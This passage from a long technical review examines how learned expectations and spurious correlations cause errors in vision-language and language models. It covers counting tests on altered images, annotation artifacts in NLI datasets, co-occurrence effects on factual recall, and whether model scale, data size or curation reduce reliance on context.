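Here *x* is the sentence, $\hat w$ is the word the model prefers without the picture, and $w_{\text{gold}}$ is the right word. If the model gave "volleyball" a probability of 0.6 and "soccer" 0.006, the score would be about 0.99.

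Some models answered all the separate questions correctly and still filled in the wrong word. This happened slightly more often when the score was 0.99 or higher. After answering the separate questions correctly, the five models tested chose the right word in 90% to 96% of cases in that range and in 93% to 98% of cases with lower scores. The largest difference, 7.8 points, comes from about one error in 43 cases with lower scores and ten in 99 with higher scores. Expectation can therefore override correct perception, but in this test it seldom did once a model had rejected the false alternative.

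The researchers also reworded sentences to weaken the expectation, for example by changing "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her". This could change the final word even though the picture and the answers to the other questions stayed the same. They selected these examples to show that the effect exists, so the examples don't indicate how common it is.

Fang and colleagues argue that such errors are hard to separate from the abilities that make these models useful. The statistical associations that lead models to identify volleyball correctly in most pictures also lead them to suggest it wrongly in this one. Suppressing the language model's learned associations could therefore also remove useful knowledge. The study didn't test this, so the argument is based only on how the models work.

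Suppose one in 100,000 photographed chickens has a third leg, while in one of every 1,000 photographs another bird's leg makes an ordinary chicken appear to have three. About 99 of every 100 chickens that appear to have three legs are then ordinary, so "two" is the better answer. A model that didn't use the fact that chickens normally have two legs would be less accurate on such photographs.

The example depends on the extra leg being doubtful, but in CounterCount the changed parts are fully visible. People know how many ears a rabbit usually has and still answer almost perfectly, so knowing the usual number evidently doesn't prevent accurate counting. A model can keep its expectation, but it needs to give it less weight when the picture is clear.

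### Models from the second half of 2026

The latest scores on pictures with altered parts come from a revision of CounterCount made in or after September 2026. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, scored 96.9% on the ordinary pictures and 47.5% on the edited ones. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the edited pictures, scoring 64.6% and 62.1%. The models ran with reasoning turned off, so these scores may understate how well they perform for users. Nobody seems to have published results for GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 on a test of this kind.

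Two tests from November 2026 cover some of the newest models, but they measure visual errors in general. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions that three people had all answered correctly, and removed any that a model could answer without the picture. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, solving 65.6% of the questions in at least one of three tries. It also had the best result on counting, at 27.5%. The researchers had removed questions that models already answered reliably, so these scores are lower than the models would get on a typical set of easy questions. The scores still suggest that counting remains weak even when a question can't be answered from memory.

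Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, with and without images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four versions of a question. The best score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

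Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. One published question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A wrong answer could come from poor counting, expecting hot coffee to steam, or missing faint steam, and the score doesn't distinguish these. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the exam doesn't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general.

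Expectation is a more plausible cause of an error reported in *NOBODY Was There* (2026), also from November. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon mentioned a person in more than half of their captions for images that showed nobody. Among GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, each newer model's captions differed more from human-written ones. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that newer models may have trained on more footage from wearable cameras, where the wearer is present but out of the frame.

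## Spurious associations learned from text alone

A model may have learned from text how many legs a chicken has, and such expectations can also mislead a language model that never receives an image. In text, the core feature is the meaning of a sentence or the truth of a claim. The context feature might be word choice, sentence structure, or a name that often appears nearby.

Spurious cues in text, such as the word "not", are harder to separate from a sentence than a background is from a bird, because they are part of the sentence's meaning. Joshi and colleagues argue that this is true of many features that language researchers call spurious, and found that removing one from a model's internal representation significantly hurt performance. Eisenstein discusses a stricter proposal by Gardner and colleagues, under which every simple correlation between a word and a label is spurious, so "amazing"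 in a restaurant review would count as spurious just as "pizza" would.

### Clues left by annotators

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The premises in SNLI, a large dataset for the task, are photo captions. Paid workers read each caption and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

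Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI's test questions, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35%. Without the premise, the classifier should have done little better than guessing, since a hypothesis such as "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts some captions and follows from others.

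The clues probably came from the workers' habits. To contradict a caption, they often added "nobody" or "never", said that someone was sleeping, or mentioned a cat (many of the photographs showed dogs). They readily used negation in these false sentences, although people who caption photographs hardly ever use it. To write something that followed from the caption, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". For a neutral sentence, they often added a purpose, which made the sentence longer. The official instructions may have encouraged these habits, because their sample answers included "There are animals outdoors" and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

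Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test questions into those their classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). Of three models that received both sentences, the best scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that such models rely heavily on the clues. But a model that used only the classifier's clues would get every hard question wrong, so the best model must often have used the premise too. The hard questions may also be harder for other reasons, which would explain some of the gap.

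Deleting the easy examples from the training data wouldn't necessarily help. If someone removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would become a sign of the other two labels.

Replacing the human writers with a model may not help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes a classifier, trained only on SNLI's hypotheses, that scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses therefore seem to follow the same patterns more consistently than the human-written ones. By contrast, hypothesis-only models did poorly on *Adversarial NLI* (2019), whose examples people wrote specifically to defeat existing models.

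### Overlapping words

A model that receives both sentences can learn a different shortcut, which is to predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests this rule and two narrower versions of it, and counts how many training examples in MultiNLI support and contradict each rule.

| The hypothesis follows if it is... | Example where the rule fails | Supporting examples | Contradicting examples |
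|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

The rules are right for 89% to 95% of the examples they cover, which is close to the 95% of Waterbirds training images where the background matches the bird. In 133 of the 261 exceptions to the broadest rule, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could fit these exceptions by adding a second rule for negation without abandoning the first.

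McCoy and colleagues built their test set, HANS, from templates. It has 30,000 sentence pairs, and the rules give the right answer for half of them. The researchers trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, then one of the best. All four were nearly always right on that half. On the other half, accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT did better on some sentence types but scored 0% when the subject and object changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

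BERT did well on other tests that require telling a subject from an object, so it probably encoded the distinction but didn't use it here. McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure largely to the shortage of counterexamples in MultiNLI. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data made the errors less severe, which supports their explanation.

Chance also affects which rule a model learns. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) trained BERT 100 times on the same data. The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but their HANS scores varied widely, so a copy's MultiNLI score doesn't show which rule it learned.

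### Facts and frequent companions

Models that learn from web text instead of labelled sentence pairs can still learn misleading associations, because some names often appear together. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied how this affects the facts that models recall. They had models complete statements such as "The capital of Canada is", covering 41 kinds of fact. The models had trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection, so Kang and Choi could count the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer.

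The models were less accurate when fewer of the documents about a subject also mentioned the right answer. When the possible answers were limited to those of the right kind, simply choosing the one that appeared most often with the subject recovered about 60% of the facts, and GPT-J, the largest of the four main models, did no better.

In 38% of GPT-J's errors, its answer had appeared with the subject more often than the right answer had. For example, it completed "Tim Mitchell was born in" with London, which appeared with his name in 246 documents, instead of Detroit, which appeared with it in 19. The share was 95% for the facts whose right answers appeared least often with their subjects. But when the right answer hardly ever appears with the subject, many wrong answers will have higher counts, so even random mistakes would often fit the pattern. Stronger evidence is that GPT-J's wrong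 answers in this group appeared in 26% of the subject's documents on average, compared with 1% for the right answers. Random mistakes would presumably average much less than 26%.

These counts can't show whether the model has learned a fact or only which words go together. Documents that mention both Canada and Ottawa often state that Ottawa is the capital, so a high count also means more chances to learn the fact. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, used negation to tell the two apart. They trained models further on invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria, and measured

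$$\text{negation ratio}=\frac{P(\text{Copperton}\mid\text{The capital city of Andoria is})}{P(\text{Copperton}\mid\text{The capital city of Andoria is not})}.$$

A model that has learned the fact should have a ratio well above 1. After training on ten plain statements of each fact, the models had ratios close to 1, so "not" made almost no difference. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, answered every simple question about the facts correctly, but it scored only 58.2% on multiple-choice questions and 38.8% on questions that required combining two facts, such as "Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for?"

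Zhang and colleagues also wrote passages in which the correct capital appeared with the country no more often than other cities did. For example, a passage might give each of three cities a colour and then state that the capital of Andoria is the green one. After training on these passages, the same model scored 98.8% and 92.5%. Models therefore seem to learn mainly which words go together from plain statements, at least when they learn a few facts late in training. However, the passages also gave the model practice in combining statements, which may have helped with the harder questions.

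### Sentence form and subject area

A model can also learn to associate the grammatical form of a question with a topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked a model "Where is Paris located?" and got the answer "France". They then asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but makes no sense, and again got "France".

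The model may have learned that the answer to a sentence of this form is usually a country. But "Paris" alone could be enough to produce "France". To separate these explanations, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples based on Wikipedia facts. They gave each subject area its own sentence form and kept the wording neutral. For countries, a sentence might link a place to its country with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with".

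They then tested each model on five variants of the sentences. The form came from the same subject area as the fact in some tests and from a different area in others. For example, a place and its country might appear in the form used for artistic genres. The table shows the range of accuracy across the three chat-tuned models. It illustrates the variants with the Paris question, which was not part of this experiment.

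| Variant | Example | Form from the same area | Form from another area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: training wording | Where is Paris located? | 0.92–0.94 | 0.40–0.51 |
| Synonym: same form and meaning | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91–0.93 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Antonym: same form, changed meaning | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90–0.93 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Disfluent: same form, random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13–0.24 | 0.24–0.27 |
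| Paraphrase: same meaning, new form | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.53–0.84 | 0.44–0.63 |

Both columns used the same kind of name pairs, so a memorised link between a place and its country can't explain why accuracy fell from above 0.9 to between 0.4 and 0.5. The models had learned to connect each sentence form with a subject area.

It's less clear that the models relied on grammar alone. Nonsense sentences with the right sequence of parts of speech scored at most 0.24, so this experiment doesn't reproduce the "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" result. The antonym sentences scored much higher, perhaps because they kept more of the original words.

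The neutral wording also makes the task unusual, because the training sentences never stated which relation they were about, whereas a question about food in Paris contains the word "food". Apart from the names, the sentences' form was the only clue to the relation, so it was reasonable for the models to use it. The experiment shows that models can learn such an association, but not how strongly they would rely on it when the words of a question make its subject clear.

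Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. When they replaced words with synonyms in a tweet sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with forms they counted as belonging to the task and 0.48 with others. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 with both. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results "speculative" because they couldn't confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2.

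The method has another problem, which also affects the OLMo-2 results. The researchers counted a form as belonging to the task if the model answered that example correctly with its exact wording, and as foreign if it answered wrongly. A model that gets a question wrong will often get it wrong again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, so some drop would appear for foreign forms even without any link between form and subject. The samples also look small, since Llama's scores on the tweets are all multiples of a sixth for forms that belong to the task and of a ninth for foreign forms.

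### Surnames and invented people

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) controlled the strength of a spurious association in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They linked surnames to attributes, much as surnames ending in "-kov" suggest a Russian birthplace. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability ρ. Otherwise, they chose the attribute at random from all possible values.

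The researchers trained small language models from scratch on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, with 50 different texts about each person. They then took 2,000 people from the training data and changed their middle names to create 2,000 people who didn't exist. They asked the models for the birthplaces of both groups. Any answer about a nonexistent person is a hallucination, and a detection method has to distinguish these answers from the true ones. Some methods use the probabilities a model assigns to its words, while others examine its internal activity.

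Several methods worked well when ρ was 0, but most did badly when ρ was 0.9. The reason is easy to see from the probabilities. Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities. For an unknown person, the best available estimate gives the city suggested by the surname a probability of

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{100}.$$

At ρ = 0 this is 1%, so a model that has learned the statistics should be very unsure about a stranger and confident about someone it has learned about. At ρ = 0.9 it is about 90%, and the model should be confident about both, so high confidence no longer shows that it has learned about the person.

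The same thing happened when the researchers continued training SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model, on the invented people. Fine-tuning models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as ρ rose. In a further experiment, the misleading clue was the form of the question instead of the surname, and most detection methods again got worse as the correlation strengthened. This is some independent evidence that models can learn to use sentence form as a clue.

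Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this for a much simpler learner. In one region of their data, the label is +1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01, so the average label is 0.98. In another region, both labels are equally likely and the average is zero. The proof covers certain methods that fit every training example exactly and still predict new examples well. With enough data, these methods' predictions for new points approach 0.98 in the first region and zero in the second. A detector that flags predictions with magnitudes below a threshold smaller than 0.98 will then miss the errors in the first region. A learner that only memorised its examples would avoid this problem, but it couldn't predict anything new.

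In the first region, though, 99% of the confident predictions are right, and the theorem shows only that confidence can't identify the other 1%. Similarly, guessing a birthplace from a surname would usually succeed for a new person from the same invented population. The guess counts as an error in the experiment because the person doesn't exist and the model should have said it didn't know.

### When the right answer is also a frequent companion

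To look for the same effect in existing models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They couldn't set ρ, so they used Wikipedia to estimate how closely each question was associated with the model's answer:

$$J=\frac{\text{articles that mention both}}{\text{articles that mention either}}$$

The questions were sorted into five groups by this score. Models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 stated higher confidence in answers with higher scores and repeated them more consistently across ten tries. For two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detection method got worse as the score rose. In the highest group, most methods were barely better than guessing.

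In one example, the model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It answered "Association for Computing Machinery", but the right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" has a score of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model followed the general association with computer scientists instead of the specific fact about Adve. But Adve's name also has a higher score with the wrong answer (0.0006 against 0.0002), so the general association may not be the only cause.

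An association with a high score can be real. Paris and France, for example, often appear together because Paris is in France. The rise in confidence seems to be an average over right and wrong answers, so some of it may come from facts that the models have learned well. The poorer detection of wrong answers is stronger evidence, since a detector has to separate right from wrong answers within each group. But wrong answers with high scores may be near misses, such as another society in the same field, and these could be hard to detect for other reasons. A better measure would compare the wrong answer's score with the right answer's on every question, as in the Adve example.

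Other researchers use co-occurrence as evidence that an answer is true. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) describes a system that treats an answer as suspect if the names in it never appear together in the training corpus. Of the false answers that this check missed, 59% to 68% linked two names that do appear together but in a different relation. Counts are also an imperfect guide to truth because text reflects what people choose to write about, as Gordon and Van Durme found with murders and breathing. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that counts of word sequences in the training data, on their own, only weakly predict hallucination.

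More recent tests about scientists suggest that the strength of an association does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists and a final fact that ruled one out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist 23.9% of the time with little reasoning and 6.2% with more. GPT-5.2 was wrong 10.3% of the time even at its higher reasoning setting. In 61% of Claude's errors with little reasoning, it had correctly answered separate questions about the deciding fact for both scientists. When given both scientists' profiles, Claude made almost no errors.

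Fame doesn't explain these mistakes. At the higher setting, GPT-5.2 was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong scientist was the more famous one and 13.5% of the time otherwise. Hu and colleagues suggest that the cause is a link between a scientist and a particular award, institution or field, but they didn't measure how often the two appeared together in the training data.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured the strength of such links by taking attributes that both scientists shared and comparing how often a model mentioned them when describing each one. The links were about equally strong in questions the model got wrong and those it got right, with average differences of 34 and 32 percentage points. A strong link does little harm if the rest of the question favours the same answer, but clues favoured opposite answers more often in the questions the model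 got wrong (19.3% of pairs, compared with 13.7%).

### Controlled training, fine-tuning and correlation

The surname experiment by Wang and colleagues is the strongest evidence that a correlation in text can cause a model to invent facts, because they changed only the correlation. Its weakness is that the text is so simple. Each invented person has only six attributes, and only the surname gives any clue to them. Real text about a person offers many other clues, some of which would contradict a misleading surname.

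Tong and colleagues tested the effect of frequency separately from truth by fine-tuning three models that had already learned from ordinary text. They invented 50 pairs of people with several facts in common, then trained the models on text that mentioned one shared fact more often for one person than for the other. The fact was equally true of both, so there was no factual reason to prefer either.

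As the imbalance grew, all three models more strongly favoured the person who had appeared with the fact more often. On the researchers' scale, the preference rose from 0.01 to 0.56 for Ministral-3 but only from 0.002 to 0.06 for Llama-3.2. Frequency can therefore change a model's answers even when neither answer is truer, though the effect varies greatly between models. The researchers adjusted only the last part of each network, and a few facts learned late in training may influence a model differently from facts scattered through trillions of words.

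The results from existing models cover real facts and ordinary questions, but they can't separate the effect of frequency from the many other differences between common and rare facts. Kang and Choi could count words in the corpus their main models had trained on. Wang and colleagues had to use Wikipedia as a substitute for GPT-5's training data, and Hu and colleagues had no counts. These results are useful mainly because they agree with the controlled experiments.

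Researchers could test how frequency affects a model's answers about real facts by removing some of the documents that link a name to a frequent but wrong answer, retraining the model and asking it the same questions. OLMo-2 would suit this test because researchers can search its training corpus.

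## Whether larger models and larger corpora remove the problem

The usual way to improve a model is to make it larger and train it on more data, and there are good reasons to expect this to weaken spurious associations. Suppose a hypothetical corpus contains 10,000 photographs of polar bears, 500 of them without snow. A corpus five times as large, collected in the same way, would have 2,500 without snow, so the model would have more examples to learn from about what the bear itself looks like. A larger model can also represent finer details, such as the shape of the head.

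However, the larger corpus would also have 47,500 polar bears on snow, so snow would be exactly as good a clue as before. A larger network can use its extra capacity to recognise snow more reliably or to memorise the exceptions.

Qu and Xie add that no corpus can cover every combination of things. The 21,718 words they kept from LAION-400M form about 236 million pairs and 1.7 trillion triples. A model that represented each object separately wouldn't need to train on every combination, but their results suggest that CLIP only partly represents objects this way.

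### Two studies with different answers

Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public contrastive models from 16 families on ImageNet, on CelebA's faces and on UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object can mislead a model. They calculated rank correlations between model size and accuracy, which equal 1 when both put the models in the same order.

| Rank correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
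|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

In one study, larger models didn't help when several features were misleading at once, but larger and better corpora did. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found in tests on animal photographs that larger models lost less accuracy on unusual backgrounds, while more training pairs alone didn't reduce the loss. Both studies support using curated corpora.

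The correlations are weak evidence about causes, since the 194 models differ in many ways and many are closely related. Comparisons between models that differ in only one respect are more informative.

### Model size

Both studies tested a series of models trained on LAION-2B. In the table, the letters give the model's size, from smallest to largest, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches it divides an image into. "Drop" is the difference in accuracy between CounterAnimal's easy and hard photographs, and the next column gives the error rate on the hard photographs divided by the error rate on the easy ones.

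| Model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) | Ratio of error rates | UrbanCars worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 1.7 | 67.2 |
| L/14 | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 1.9 | 72.8 |
| H/14 | 85.7 | 73.1 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 48.8 |
| g/14 | 86.8 | 73.3 | 13.5 | 2.0 | 70.0 |
| bigG/14 | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 1.9 | 78.4 |

On CounterAnimal, the drop roughly halves. But a drop can shrink because a model makes fewer mistakes of every kind, and it can be small because a model performs badly overall. One CLIP model trained on DataComp's smallest subset, of 1.4 million pairs, had a drop of 0.01 points because it recognised almost none of the animals.

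Wang and colleagues therefore also used effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on the hard photographs with what a trend line predicts from its accuracy on the easy ones. Larger models did better by this measure too. The largest model in the table got 23% of the hard photographs wrong, compared with 47% for the smallest. But the largest was wrong 1.9 times as often on the hard photographs as on the easy ones, while the smallest was wrong 1.7 times as often. The improvement therefore looks more like better recognition of animals in general than a weaker link to backgrounds.

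On UrbanCars, scores rise, fall by 24 points and rise again as models get larger. Sarridis and colleagues found 11 groups of models that differed only in size and compared all 26 pairs of sizes within those groups. On average, the larger model scored 2.63 points higher on ImageNet, 0.56 lower on CelebA and 4.22 lower on UrbanCars. On UrbanCars, the larger model scored higher in 12 pairs, lower in 13 and the same in one.

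The average loss on UrbanCars comes from two series of models, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, both trained on Google's WebLI. In nine of the 26 comparisons, which cover these two series at several image resolutions, the larger model lost an average of 14.9 points. In the other 17, it gained an average of 1.5 points. The results therefore don't establish that larger models generally do worse.

Worst-group accuracy on a task with two answers can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to context. The models had to choose between phrases such as "a photo of a sedan car" for urban cars and "a photo of a pickup car" for country cars. A model that slightly favoured the country phrases everywhere would get more urban cars wrong, and its worst-group accuracy would fall even if it relied on the background no more than before. This could explain why three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored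 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on the worst group. Each model's accuracy on all eight groups would show whether it does.

The wording of the templates affects the result. When Sarridis and colleagues used 80 templates instead of one, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. The higher correlation is still small, but it is unlikely to be chance if the models were independent. Wang and colleagues also tried 80 templates, and larger models still had smaller drops.

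The two studies agree better when only the background is considered. Sarridis and colleagues sorted the UrbanCars images by whether the background and the second object were typical for the car. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both were typical, 0.49 when only the background was atypical, 0.25 when only the second object was atypical, and 0.16 when both were atypical. CounterAnimal varies only backgrounds, so it couldn't have shown the weaker correlation for atypical objects.

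UrbanCars images are also pasted together, while CounterAnimal uses real photographs in which the animal's pose may change with its surroundings. Larger models might recognise unusual poses better without being better at ignoring an object next to a car.

Qu and Xie also found little improvement in larger models when they tested the effect of accompanying objects. They tested four CLIP models of increasing size, all trained on LAION-400M, on generated images of common and rare object pairs. The accuracy gap between the most common and the rarest pairs fell only from 14.8 points in the smallest model to 13.4 in the largest. The largest model came from a different model family, so even this small improvement may not be due to size.

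They then built a version of LLaVA on each of the four encoders, keeping the language model the same size. Between the smallest and the largest encoder, the gap fell from 15.8 to 14.0 points on open-ended questions about photographs, from 3.8 to 3.1 on yes-or-no questions, and from 16.1 to 15.3 on questions about writing in pictures. The models in between didn't follow a consistent trend.

These results suggest that a larger contrastive model will make fewer errors in unusual surroundings, mainly because it makes fewer errors overall. They give little reason to expect that size alone will remove the spurious associations, especially those between objects.

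### The number of training pairs

Wang and colleagues base their conclusion about data size on models trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs, DataComp's 1.4 billion and LAION-2B's two billion. For L/14 models, the drops were 15.1, 9.4 and 16.0 points, respectively. The largest corpus had the largest drop, but the makers of the three corpora also selected their pairs differently, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of curation.

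LAION-400M and LAION-2B are a closer match because LAION built both in much the same way. The table adds OpenAI's corpus for comparison. B/32 and B/16 are models of similar size, but B/32 divides the image into larger patches.

| Training corpus | CounterAnimal drop, B/32 | CounterAnimal drop, B/16 | UrbanCars worst group, B/32 (%) | UrbanCars worst group, B/16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million | 23.5 | 16.5 | 29.6 | 51.2 |
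| LAION-400M | 30.2 | 20.9 | 52.0 | 66.4 |
| LAION-2B | 24.2 | 20.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 |

Training on five times as many image-text pairs made almost no difference for B/16 on either test, but it added 14 points for B/32 on UrbanCars. B/32 also improved on CounterAnimal, but this is less meaningful because Wang and colleagues used the LAION-400M version of the model to choose the photographs, which exaggerates that version's drop.

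OpenAI's corpus produced the smallest drops on CounterAnimal but the lowest scores on UrbanCars. The corpora therefore rank differently on the two tests, so some of the disagreement between the studies must come from the tests, not the choice of models.

More data did help when the starting corpus was smaller. A B/16 model trained on a 140-million-pair subset of DataComp had a drop of 21.7 points, compared with 16.1 for one trained on the full corpus. The full-corpus model also processed about 13 times as many pairs, so longer training may explain part of its advantage.

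Very small corpora probably account for much of the 0.41 correlation on UrbanCars too. Models trained on 13 million pairs averaged 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% on UrbanCars' worst group, so they had hardly learned to recognise anything. Among corpora of 400 million pairs or more, the correlation is much weaker. Models trained on LAION-400M averaged 60.3% on the worst group, compared with 63.2% for those trained on WebLI, which has 10 billion pairs, and 60.8% for those trained on a collection of 12.8 billion pairs.

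More image-text pairs clearly help a model that has too few to learn what things look like. Beyond several hundred million pairs, there is only weak evidence that adding more from the same kind of source helps further, as one would expect if the new pairs repeat the same correlations.

### Curation

Sarridis and colleagues found that models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered corpus of about two billion pairs, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars' worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which the study calls unfiltered. They attribute the gap of almost 25 points to curation alone.

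CommonCrawl-2.5B was probably curated as well. The public models that fit this description are MetaCLIP models. Hugging Face's *MetaCLIP model, huge-sized version, patch resolution 14* describes one trained on 2.5 billion pairs from Common Crawl. MetaCLIP is Meta's attempt to reproduce OpenAI's method of selecting pairs. If CommonCrawl-2.5B is MetaCLIP's data, the 25-point difference is between two methods of curation.

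The models trained on these corpora also differ. DFNDR-2B comes from the same paper as MobileCLIP2, a family of models designed together with a training method that adds machine-written captions and the outputs of stronger models to the data. Any of these could have helped on UrbanCars. The scores for CommonCrawl-2.5B vary widely, from 26.8% for H/14 to about 71% for the smaller B/16, so the average depends heavily on which models are public. The averages for the MetaCLIP-5.4B corpus are identical to those for the PE model family, evidently because both include the same models, so they cannot separate the effect of the corpus from the effect of the model design.

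DataComp is a filtered subset of CommonPool, a pool of candidate image-text pairs. Sarridis and colleagues found that models trained on DataComp-1B scored much higher than models trained on CommonPool-1B on ImageNet (77.3% against 54.0%) and CelebA (81.1% against 52.7%), but both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars.

This isn't a clean test either. A list in the GitHub thread *datasets for pretrained models*, started by mikelee-dev, shows that many models with "CommonPool" in their names were trained on filtered subsets of the pool. If the billion-pair models were too, the study compares one set of filters with a mixture of others.

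CounterAnimal gives better evidence that curation helps, because Wang and colleagues compared models of the same design. For B/16, the drop was 20.0 points with LAION-2B, 16.1 with DataComp and 14.4 with DFN-2B, a corpus selected by a network trained to recognise good pairs. For L/14, the drops were 16.0, 9.4 and 10.2. DataComp has fewer pairs than LAION-2B, so corpus size can't explain its smaller drops. As with model size, though, the ratio of error rates hardly changed. The L/14 model trained on DataComp was still wrong 1.9 times as often on the hard photographs as on the easy ones.

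None of these methods is designed to separate objects from their usual surroundings. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes the MetaCLIP approach, which evens out how often keywords appear, much as OpenAI did. If "polar bear" is too common, the method keeps fewer images of it. But if 95% of the original images show the bear on snow, about 95% of a random selection will too. Filters that score how well image and text match don't control for the surroundings either, and may even favour familiar combinations.

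Curation seems to make models more accurate, including on images with unusual backgrounds, and it can help more than adding uncurated image-text pairs. How much it affects spurious associations is unknown, and 25 points is almost certainly a poor estimate.

### A comparison that would decide it

To separate the three factors, researchers could train one design at several sizes on random subsets of a single pool, with and without filtering, and have every model process the same number of pairs. They could then test the models on the same objects in usual and unusual surroundings, using both real photographs and pasted ones, and several sets of templates. They should also report accuracy for each group, since a drop in accuracy or a worst-group score alone can mislead.

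The materials for such a test exist. *DataComp* (2023) describes a pool of 13.1 billion suitable pairs drawn from Common Crawl, published as image addresses with CLIP's similarity scores so that others can apply their own filters. The GitHub list includes seven B/32 models from the same 128-million-pair pool, one trained on the raw pool and six on differently filtered versions. These models are probably too weak for a convincing test, since the DataComp version recognised only 25.9% of CounterAnimal's easy photographs and 11.7% of the hard ones.

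*Demystifying CLIP Data* (2024) comes close to the right design at a larger scale. It compares B/32 models trained on raw web pairs, pairs selected by keyword, and pairs both selected and balanced, with 400 million pairs in each corpus and the same amount of training. Selection and balancing each raised ImageNet accuracy considerably. Testing the same models on CounterAnimal and UrbanCars would show whether the two steps also reduced reliance on context.

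### Skills that captions omit

A larger corpus has more captions that mention positions or use negation, but if people write captions the same way, the share of such captions stays the same. Kamath and colleagues tested whether the larger number is enough. They gave the four tests of omitted skills to 32 contrastive models trained on between 80 million and two billion LAION pairs, and fitted curves to show how the error rate changes with the computation used in training.

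As computation increased, error rates fell steeply on ImageNet but didn't fall on spatial relations or time. On negation, they fell very slightly, to about 87%. Counting improved more, but the curve suggests that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Varying only the model's size or only the amount of data gave similar results.

Kamath and colleagues go too far when they say these results prove that scale alone can't overcome reporting bias. The curves cover only the range they tested, and they warn that such trends can break at much larger scales. The results also concern missing skills, not false associations. Still, the results are good evidence that contrastive training on this kind of data doesn't produce these skills at any size yet tried.

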